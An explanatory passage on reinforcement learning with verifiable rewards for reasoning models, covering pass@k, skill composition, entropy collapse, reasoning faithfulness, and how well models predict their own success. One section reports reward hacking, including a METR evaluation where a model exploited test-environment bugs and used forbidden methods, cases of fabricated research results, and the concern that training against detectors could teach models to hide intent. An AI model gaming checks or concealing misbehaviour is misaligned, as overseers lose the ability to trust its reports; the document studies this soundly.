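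Programming avoids most of this problem because a wrong program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Yue and colleagues found crossing curves in programming too, which is their best defence. However, Wen and colleagues cite *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), whose RL-trained model improved pass@k at up to 1,024 attempts and kept its lead on a programming benchmark.

### Longer and broader training

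Another reply, made in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), is that the RL runs were too short or too narrow. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, *ProRL* argues that prolonged RL can let a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues add that the *ProRL* team saw new reasoning patterns emerge but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. The team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration could begin.

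The complaint about narrowness applies to the run in the table above. Each step used 128 questions, so 450 steps went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Between steps 300 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the training problems but only 1.2 on new ones. By then the model was mostly learning things specific to its training set, so the falling pass@256 may be weak evidence about RL on a broader set of problems.

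Longer training doesn't automatically help. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run whose programming score dropped sharply when the researchers continued it. In other cases, progress stopped while the KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The researchers responded by replacing the reference model with a more recent copy of the model being trained and clearing the optimizer's stored state. In Chen and colleagues' formula, a pattern's final share depends on its share in the reference model. Updating the reference therefore lets each stage build on the last, so the model can end up further from where it began.

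Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University accept that RL mostly sharpens existing behaviour when responses are short (under 8,192 tokens, for example), training data is narrow and the reward is 0 or 1 for the answer. The GRPO run of Yue and colleagues had a limit of 8,192 tokens and met the other two conditions. In Setlur and Kumar's earlier work, rewards for intermediate steps let a model solve many problems that its SFT starting point had failed in 256 attempts, while a reward for the answer alone rarely did.

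They expect RL to discover new strategies when a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. A response that tries, checks and tries again is then more likely to succeed than one that tries once, so RL rewards longer chains of attempts and checks. After enough training, the model may write a chain that the base model would almost never have written, although the base model could do each step.

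### What training never samples

A general argument against RL discovering new strategies is that on-policy RL learns only from the current model's own attempts, so it can't reinforce a response whose probability is zero. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) for this point.

Taken literally, the argument is weak because a language model gives every token some probability above zero. Sampling software can reduce the probability of unlikely tokens to zero by excluding them. Abdulsalam and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the five most likely tokens at each position. The practical version of the argument is that training includes a limited number of attempts, so a solution that occurs once in a billion attempts will almost certainly not appear in a run of a few million.

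But the budget applies to the current model, which changes throughout training. Suppose a hard problem requires two habits, each of which the base model shows in 1% of its responses. If they occur independently, both appear together in one of 10,000 responses, and a group of 16 rollouts has a 0.16% chance of containing an example. Now suppose training on easier problems reinforces each habit separately until each appears in 30% of responses. The combination then appears in 9% of responses and 78% of groups. RL can now reinforce the combination directly, even though sampling from the base model might never have produced it.

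This makes pass@k before training an unreliable upper bound on what the model can solve after training. It also suggests that experiments should check whether the base model has the parts of a solution and whether training includes problems on which using those parts earns rewards.

### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built such an experiment from artificial functions on strings. To illustrate, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, then g(f(abc)) is "cbaa". They first taught a model individual functions by next-token training, then used RL on problems that combined two of them. The model learned combinations it had never seen and also solved problems with more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task for which the model knew only the individual operations. Next-token training on the same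 data did not produce any of these results.

The model learned to combine functions only when RL rewarded it for solving problems that required combining them. In a blog post on the work, Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but left it unable to combine them. They also argue that the pass@k evidence holds only for tasks where the base model already does well.

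Other experiments mostly agree that training needs problems that combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on separate mathematical skills raised accuracy on each skill above 69% in many cases, but in almost all cases the models failed when a problem required two skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

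*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is an exception. It tested models that write simulation programs, and RL raised their accuracy on problems with unseen combinations of features, such as a moving box with gravity, from almost zero to 60–70%. The researchers suggest that combining features in code means merging modules, whereas the problems in *OMEGA* require a new line of reasoning. In both studies, accuracy stayed near zero after RL on problems that needed a qualitatively different method.

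Even within one task, models learn some combinations of skills more easily than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. Models trained with RL generalised to more numbers and to tree shapes that were absent from training. They mastered shallow, balanced trees such as (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) before deep, lopsided ones. Among trees of the same depth, they remained weakest on those nested to the right, such as 8 − (6 ÷ (1 + 2)). This suggests that the difficulty of learning a combination depends on its structure as well as its number of steps.

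Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a case where RL on combined problems failed. They extended their symbol arithmetic to chains of evaluation and inversion problems, where each part needs the result of the one before. RL on chains of three to five parts brought large gains if SFT had included two-part chains, but none if SFT had covered only the individual problems. They say this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

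### A grammar with every step open to inspection

With a commercial base model, nobody can rule out that a "new" combination was already in the pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model from scratch on a rewriting system with 20 symbols, in which they knew every rule and could check every step. Each symbol expands into one or more short strings, and a contraction reverses an expansion. Three of the rules are a → qs, q → nd and s → iq. The string "ndiq" contracts to "a" in three steps:

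1. nd becomes q, giving "qiq".
2. iq becomes s, giving "qs".
3. qs becomes a.

The model was pretrained on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In RL, it had to reduce a string to one symbol, and it received a reward of 1 if the format was valid and the last symbol was right, whether or not its steps obeyed the rules.

The model had 256 tokens for each answer. Level 1 problems fit within that limit when solved one contraction at a time, level 2 problems exceed it by one step, level 3 by two, and so on up to level 5. RL used only levels 1 to 3. To solve problems above level 1, the model must take shortcuts, either merging successive contractions into one (a macro), such as nds → a, or carrying out independent contractions in the same step, such as ndiq → qs.

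With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of the 16 test problems at level 1, 3 of 16 at level 2, 1 of 16 at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. After RL, the model solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The base model's 32,768 failed attempts at those two levels imply, with 95% confidence, that its average success rate there was below about 1 in 11,000, though they don't prove it was zero.

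The order in which the strategies developed matches the argument about parts. RL first made the model better at single contractions. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel shortcuts came later. By the end, most macros in the model's answers had already appeared in its answers at earlier checkpoints, so it had built up a stock of methods rather than finding a new shortcut by luck each time.

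Rejection fine-tuning, on the same questions with the same reward, improved performance faster at first but then levelled off, while RL with GRPO kept improving it. The model trained with rejection fine-tuning also attempted many shortcuts, but most were invalid. Invalid shortcuts stayed rare under GRPO, as expected, since it compares successes with failures.

RL's success still depended on the pretraining data. When the data contained few contractions, RL never reliably found shortcuts. More contractions helped, but mainly because more of them came in a row. When the researchers kept the number of contractions from a successful setting but broke up the sequences, RL did about as badly as with few contractions. The model needed practice with sequences of contractions, as well as the individual rules, before RL could compress those sequences.

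### Shortcuts in a pretrained language model

The grammar's macros are fixed strings, which a model could memorise. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second test with Qwen3-4B on Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through logic gates. If g₁ = B ⊕ B and g₂ = A ⊕ g₁, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", then g₁ is always false and g₂ equals A. SFT taught the model to simplify one gate at a time. The gates had made-up names so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew about logic. GRPO then rewarded the final answer under a limit of 128 tokens.

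Before RL, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit within the limit, but rarely solved the longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at the four harder levels. Each of these solutions used at least one valid macro.

| Simplification | Needed during RL | Correct uses on test circuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
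| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had learned operations rather than particular strings. It also applied these operations to a third case with the same structure, in which part of the expression is constant. It never used the last rule in the table, which works differently.

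This is good evidence that RL can assemble a procedure that the starting model almost never produces. The new strategy is a shorter way to write a known procedure, though, and the longer way failed because of the token limit. With a higher limit, the starting model would probably have solved many of these circuits one gate at a time. Neither experiment tests whether RL can find a mathematical method that makes a previously hopeless problem solvable, which would be a bigger discovery.

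### Having the parts and finding a whole solution

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL creates new abilities has no general answer, because it depends on the state of the model before RL. She measures that state in two ways. Full-solution support is how readily the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it performs each component skill when the prompt names the operation and supplies the intermediate result. If qⱼ is the accuracy on component j, coverage is that of the weakest one:

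$$\hat{c}(x) = \min_j q_j(x)$$

When support and coverage are both high, RL should mainly amplify strategies the model already has, with larger gains when the model gets one attempt than when it gets many. When coverage is high but support is low, the model's difficulty is in combining skills, and RL can help only if the model sometimes produces a complete solution that can be rewarded. When both are low, the model first needs to learn the missing skills by some means other than RL. High support with low coverage suggests that the researcher has split the task into the wrong parts or tested those parts badly.

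Qu tested these ideas on five-digit strings with two operations. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. In that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Three small models each received different SFT, then the same GRPO training on problems with two to four operations. The table gives pass@64 on 150 new problems, before and after RL.

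| SFT before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| First operation, then 300 combined examples | 3.3% → 37.6% | 2.0% → 24.2% | 9.3% → 55.1% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 combined examples | 18.0% → 48.2% | 63.3% → 99.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| Both operations, then 300 combined examples | 89.3% → 100% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

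The three models that had learned the two operations separately performed each one almost perfectly, but two of them gained nothing from RL. With a hundred examples that combined the operations, complete solutions occasionally appeared, and RL then made them much more common.

Gemma seems to be an exception to the rule, because it solved none of the test problems before RL but improved after it. Qu found in Gemma's logs that, before RL began, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Correct solutions were therefore very rare but possible before RL, even though none appeared on the test problems. Qu looked for this explanation after seeing the result, so it still needs to be tested on new models.

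The evidence for primitive coverage is weaker. In the second row of the table, the models almost always failed when asked to perform the second operation on its own, but they used it correctly in some complete solutions, and RL improved their performance. The isolated test therefore missed a skill the models had in context. Qu acknowledges that her experiments don't establish that coverage predicts anything beyond what support does.

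### Real conflicts and different starting points

Differences between the starting models explain much of the dispute. In Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, the base model already solved 69% of new competition problems and 96% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so RL could earn plenty of reward by making those solutions more frequent. In the grammar experiment, the base model had almost no solutions to the hard problems, but the easier problems rewarded the parts of those solutions. Abdulsalam and colleagues refute the general claim that RL can't go beyond what a base model produces in practice, but their results don't contradict the measurements on mathematics benchmarks.

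Earlier training may matter in the same way for real models. Qu cites *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), which applied RL directly to partly pretrained models and raised performance at both small and large k. When the models went through SFT before RL, RL tended to narrow their output instead.

The disagreement between Krishnamurthy and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues may have the same explanation. Both started with individual skills, but only Yuan and colleagues saw RL teach a model to combine them, much as Gemma learned and the two Qwen models did not. The results are consistent if Yuan and colleagues' model occasionally combined functions before RL and the symbol-arithmetic model never did. Researchers could check by counting how many of its own RL training problems each model solves before RL starts.

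Two disagreements remain. *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* report opposite results on combining skills that RL had not trained together, and no one has yet directly tested the proposed explanation that code is easier to merge than reasoning. The second disagreement is about whether the base model's correct answers at large k come from valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked a small number by hand, from 7-billion-parameter models, and found mostly valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues used automated checks on a 32-billion-parameter model and found that many of its correct AIME answers rested on flawed or incomplete reasoning. To settle this, mathematicians would need to grade the same responses from the same models, after agreeing on how to treat skipped steps and errors that cancel out.

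## What a reward for right answers fails to select

In the GRPO run of Yue and colleagues, accuracy on new problems rose while pass@256 fell. A reward for right answers gives no extra credit for a second way of solving a problem or for reasoning that supports the answer, and it gives full credit to a response that passes the check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each of these gaps can become a problem while the training reward keeps rising.

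### Entropy falls as accuracy rises

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked entropy and accuracy during RL on eleven open models, with no penalty for leaving the starting model. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in accuracy. A simple curve fitted the relation between the two:

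$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

R is the score on test problems, H is the entropy of the model's next-token choices, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy, and the score rises linearly as that number falls. With illustrative values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, cutting H from 1 to 0.5 raises the score from 0.26 to 0.47. Cutting H the rest of the way to 0 raises it only to the ceiling, b − a = 0.60.

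The update rule explains why entropy usually falls. The network gives each possible token v a score z_v and converts the scores into probabilities. If an update changes the scores by small amounts Δz_v, the probability of v changes by π(v) times the difference between Δz_v and the average change. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z_v\big)$$

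Entropy falls when the update raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. It rises when an unlikely token leads to a good result or a likely one leads to a bad result. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its score stayed mostly positive throughout training, because the model's successes came mostly from tokens that were already likely.

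A small fraction of tokens accounts for much of the covariance, so the researchers tried limiting updates only on those tokens. One version, KL-Cov, penalises changes to their probabilities. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the team's code, KL-Cov raised Qwen2.5-32B's score after RL from 21.8% to 36.8% on AIME 2024 and from 16.2% to 30.8% on AIME 2025. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 1.4 and 3.3 points. The ceiling in the formula therefore applies to runs that do nothing to preserve entropy.

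Later results make entropy look more like a warning sign than a measure of training progress. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that early entropy collapse generally went with worse test performance. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on, and its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH-500. In one run in the same paper, accuracy with Clip-Cov, the other method from Cui and colleagues, dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses ran to the token limit without giving an answer. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) compared models that began RL with higher and lower entropy and found no clear difference between them afterwards.

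Very low entropy can stall training. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), a Qwen model wrote nearly identical rollouts within each group of eight after 5.8 epochs of SFT. Rollouts that similar tend to get the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to compare. The model's pass@10 fell from 0.53 to 0.18 between steps 50 and 200. A DeepSeek model trained with the same GRPO settings kept enough variety in its rollouts to avoid this.

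Some of the decline in entropy does not depend on which answers are right. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, even when rewards are random. Developers can therefore slow the decline by changing the two limits.

### Losing a solution that works equally well

Suppose a model uses reasoning patterns A, B and C with starting shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. A and B both succeed 80% of the time, and C succeeds 20% of the time. The model's accuracy is then 0.62, which is 0.18 below the success rate of A and B. In the equation of Chen and colleagues, A's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09 and B's at 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036. A gains faster only because the model already uses it more. In a numerical solution of the equations, A's share has grown to 0.86 and B's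 has shrunk to 0.12 by the time C's has dropped to 0.02.

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that in RLVR generally, when several solutions are correct, the one that starts out most likely tends to dominate.

The reward doesn't favour A over B, though, because they succeed equally often. With a KL penalty, the best policy in Chen and colleagues' theory therefore keeps the two in their original ratio of 5 to 2. Without the penalty, B is lost because of the path that training takes.

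### Strategies that spread to the wrong problems

Nguyen and colleagues were mainly interested in what training on one problem does to the others. Every problem uses the same weights, so an update on response y to problem x also changes the probability of response y′ to problem x′. For a small learning rate η, the change is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

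A(x, y) is the advantage of y. The product of the two gradients is positive if the same change in the weights would make both responses more likely, and negative if a change that makes one more likely would make the other less likely. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "negative interference" for cases where training on one problem makes correct solutions to other problems less likely.

One study trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. As training went on, the models became less likely to produce the base models' correct solutions. This alone is weak evidence of harm, since the old text also becomes less likely when a model words the same solution differently. The stretches of training with the most negative interference on the test problems also had the largest drops in pass@128, which is stronger evidence. But this is still a correlation,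 and a general narrowing of the model's output could cause both.

Their best example involves code reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math models. The models solved the training problems more accurately in ordinary prose, but the Minerva test problems more accurately in code. During RL, prose gradually displaced code on Minerva too, and the models did worse on the problems that had suited code. On that test, GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 11.6% to 29.4% but lowered its pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%. Shao and colleagues saw the opposite shift, towards code, in the same model, so the model alone doesn't determine the direction. Because a model uses the same weights for every problem, a strategy reinforced in training can spread to test problems, but this does harm only if those problems need a different approach.

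Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, trains only on problems where the model's most likely response is wrong. It also reverses the direction of the KL penalty. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's responses, so a solution the model has stopped writing barely counts. SELF averages over the base model's responses, which penalizes the trained model for forgetting them. With SELF, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 30.4% accuracy and a pass@256 of 71.7% on Minerva, better than GRPO on both and above the base model's coverage. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage stayed slightly below the base model's. Because SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, it isn't clear from these scores which change helped.

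### Rewarding several answers at once

Another approach is to make a second right answer worth something. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, had Qwen3-8B list K different answers after a single chain of thought and rewarded it for each correct one:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{Y}^*]$$

Here 𝒴* is the set of correct answers, and a separate format reward discourages duplicates. With K = 1 and one correct answer, this is ordinary RLVR. When K is larger, responses no longer need to vary from one sample to the next, because each response contains several different answers.

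DDXPlus is a set of medical cases in which several diagnoses can be plausible. In 30 diagnoses per case, a model trained to give one answer produced about four different diagnoses on average, and a model trained to give three at a time produced about eight. With three diagnoses per case, the three-answer model raised the share that were correct from 62% to 79% and cut the total length from 1,191 to 677 tokens, since it didn't have to repeat its reasoning. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses, without retraining it, gave 67%.

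On this task, accuracy for a single chosen diagnosis fell from 50% to 42%. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, accuracy rose from 29% to 49%, but the single-answer model is a poor baseline there, because the untrained model scored 34% when asked for three programs.

The programming results also show that variety is hard to reward. Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their code had a different structure. In one of their examples, two of the three programs both compare the lengths of two numbers written as text, and differ mainly in where they store intermediate values. A reward for distinct answers needs a definition of "distinct", and a model can meet a loose definition without finding another method.

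### Reasoning that the answer does not need

If a model can reach the right answer without its written reasoning, good reasoning is no more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, so the reward does nothing to preserve it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of the reasoning before and after RLVR. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) tests whether the model's answer depends on the text. The researchers cut the chain of thought off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p_k of the answer it gave after its full reasoning of T tokens. They then compare each p_k with the final probability p_T:

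$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows with the difference between them. A CIR near zero means cutting the reasoning short made little difference.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) tests whether the text would lead someone else to an answer. After any explicit statement of the answer is removed, another model, GPT-4o-mini, answers from the reasoning twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because it doesn't check the individual steps.

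Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that programs can check. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On advanced geometry, the model wrote out line equations and computed where the lines met, and both measures rose. On a task of rotating and cropping grids of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

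Reasoning can be useful and still have a low CIR. Suppose a model's probability for its answer jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 a fifth of the way through, and it spends the rest of the text checking. Its CIR is about 0.07 (using natural logarithms), although the first fifth was essential. By the end of training, 18 of the 40 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, and the score alone doesn't show whether the reasoning on those tasks succeeded early or contributed nothing.

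In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer immediately, with no reasoning. The models that reasoned scored about 5 percentage points lower than these copies on tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, and about 18 points higher on tasks where either measure had stayed high. So whether RLVR keeps the reasoning useful depends largely on whether the task requires it. A 3-billion-parameter model can apparently learn to do some of these puzzles without intermediate text, and a larger model might learn to do more of them that way.

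Two repairs worked. One was to fine-tune the model before RL on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. The researchers tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 by the end of RL, compared with 0.05 without them, and SR reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. The model evidently could use written reasoning on these tasks, but RL alone hadn't led it to do so.

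The other repair adds CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding either one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could exploit the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the results with paraphrases of the question removed, and the improvement remained. A model could exploit the CIR reward by putting off its decision until the last few tokens, but SR also rose under that reward, which suggests that the model did more than delay its decision.

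### Passing the check without doing the task

Reward hacking can happen with a checking program as well as with a learned reward model, because the program can contain mistakes too.

Suppose that seven of eight rollouts attempt a hard programming task honestly and one of those succeeds, while the eighth passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests. The feature formula gives the exploit a net push of +1.73 and honest work −1.73, even though honest work produced one of the two successes. If six of the seven honest attempts had succeeded, the pushes would have been only +0.38 and −0.38. Exploits therefore gain most on tasks that the model can rarely do properly. Like any other strategy, an exploit must appear in at least one rollout before training can reinforce it. Checking 17 × 24 against a stored answer leaves little to exploit, but software tasks offer many more opportunities because the model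 can often run code in the environment where the tests run.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported how much such behaviour can distort a measurement. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts:

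| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The last figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results in its documentation.

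Cheating on long tasks is what we would expect from the arithmetic above, but METR tested a finished model and didn't trace the behaviour to RL. It also notes that the prompts and the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. To establish the cause, researchers would need to compare a model before and after RL on the same tasks, and test whether fixing the flaws in the training checks reduces cheating elsewhere.

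Developers can add a cheating detector to the reward so that detected cheating earns nothing, but training then favours cheating that the detector misses, because it still earns full reward. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought, because such training could push a model to conceal its intentions. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, which METR finds somewhat reassuring. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection.

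## How self-knowledge is measured, and how well models predict their own success

Since RLVR doesn't reward a model for judging its own reliability accurately, researchers test this separately, using a confidence estimate for each task.

### What a confidence estimate is about

A model's self-knowledge covers which facts it holds, which tasks it can do and how reliable a particular answer is. Naming the capital of Australia depends mostly on one stored fact, while fixing a bug in a large program takes many steps, any of which could go wrong. Once the model has answered 408 to 17 × 24, it can judge that answer by looking at its working.

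Kadavath and colleagues named two of these estimates in 2022. P(IK), for "I know", is the model's estimated probability that it knows the answer to a question, and P(True) is its estimated probability that an answer it has already written is right (*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, 2026). Kaddour, Patel and colleagues added P(IS), for "I succeed", to cover tasks that take many actions (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026).

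A model can state its confidence before or after it attempts a task. In-advance confidence helps someone decide whether to hand over the task, and after-the-fact confidence helps them decide whether to trust the result.

### Ways to elicit confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a number, such as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the model generates the number as text, and it may have picked up habits such as answering "90%" to everything.

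Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities. They can ask it "Is this answer correct?" and check the probability of "yes", or check the probability it assigned to the words of its own answer. The second measure depends partly on phrasing, since "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" have different probabilities even though they give the same answer. Outsiders can't access these probabilities for many commercial models.

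Measuring agreement among sampled answers requires no such access. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence estimate is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation as generating one answer, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets an estimate of 1.0.

Finally, researchers can let the model choose whether to attempt a task, decline it or pass it on. A choice shows only whether the model's confidence is above some threshold, and the threshold should depend on how bad a failure would be.

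These methods can give different results for the same model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the confidence numbers a model states and its token probabilities measure different things, and the stated numbers are mostly too high.

### Calibration and discrimination

Let p̂ᵢ be the model's confidence on task i, and let yᵢ be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The simplest measure of calibration is overconfidence, the average confidence minus the actual success rate. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in that average, so researchers also use expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the tasks into bins of similar confidence and average the gap between confidence and success in each bin:

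$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, out of N in total. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared error of each estimate:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

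$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(\hat{p}_{\text{success}} > \hat{p}_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat{p}_{\text{success}} = \hat{p}_{\text{failure}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose four models each attempt ten tasks and solve five:

| Confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 on all ten | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on the five solved, 0.8 on the five failed | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 1 |
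| 0.5 on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on the five solved, 0.1 on the five failed | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

The model that gives 0.9 and 0.8 is badly overconfident, but its estimates separate every success from every failure. A user who knew this could check every answer below 0.85 and catch all five mistakes. Its ECE is still the worst in the table if 0.8 and 0.9 fall into different bins. The model that always gives 0.5 has a perfect ECE, but its estimates don't help a user decide which answers to check.

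Calibration is also easier to repair than discrimination. If a model gives 0.9 to every task it solves and 0.8 to every task it fails, someone with past results can relabel those scores as 1 and 0, but no relabelling can separate tasks that all got the same score. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction between poor calibration, which leads users to misread a confidence score, and a lack of discrimination, which makes the score uninformative.

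AUROC depends on the tasks as well as the model. If half of a test is simple sums and the other half is unsolved problems, almost any model will get a high AUROC. AUROC values are safest to compare when they come from the same tasks.

### Predicting success on 1,140 coding tasks

Most earlier work on confidence concerned answers that a model had already given. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on models' confidence before they attempt a task. In the simplest, they showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They told the model not to solve the task but to give the probability that it could, and warned that wrongly predicting success could have very bad consequences. The model attempted the task in a separate conversation.

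Every model was overconfident. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their estimates contained some information about which tasks they would solve. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, and their AUROC seemed to improve, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

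The researchers turned off hidden reasoning for this test because a reasoning model could otherwise use it to solve the task and then report the result as a prediction. The results therefore describe what these models can tell about a task without working on it.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers in a row to solve a BigCodeBench task, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. For each offer, it estimated its probability of success and accepted or declined. Earlier offers, programs and results stayed in the conversation, and the instructions stated that past failures on accepted offers were a sign of overconfidence.

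Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that all the original models could solve and 193 that none could. Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, can come in 2⁹ = 512 orders, and each model went through all of them. Half of all contracts were solvable, so the expected profit per contract is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{profit}] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_S - a_F)$$

where a_S and a_F are the shares of solvable and unsolvable contracts that the model accepts. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, as does declining everything. Perfect self-knowledge earns 50 cents per contract.

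GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell sharply, to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved considerably, while Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than every Sonnet model. At the end, all the models still predicted success more than half the time, although they could not complete half of the tasks.

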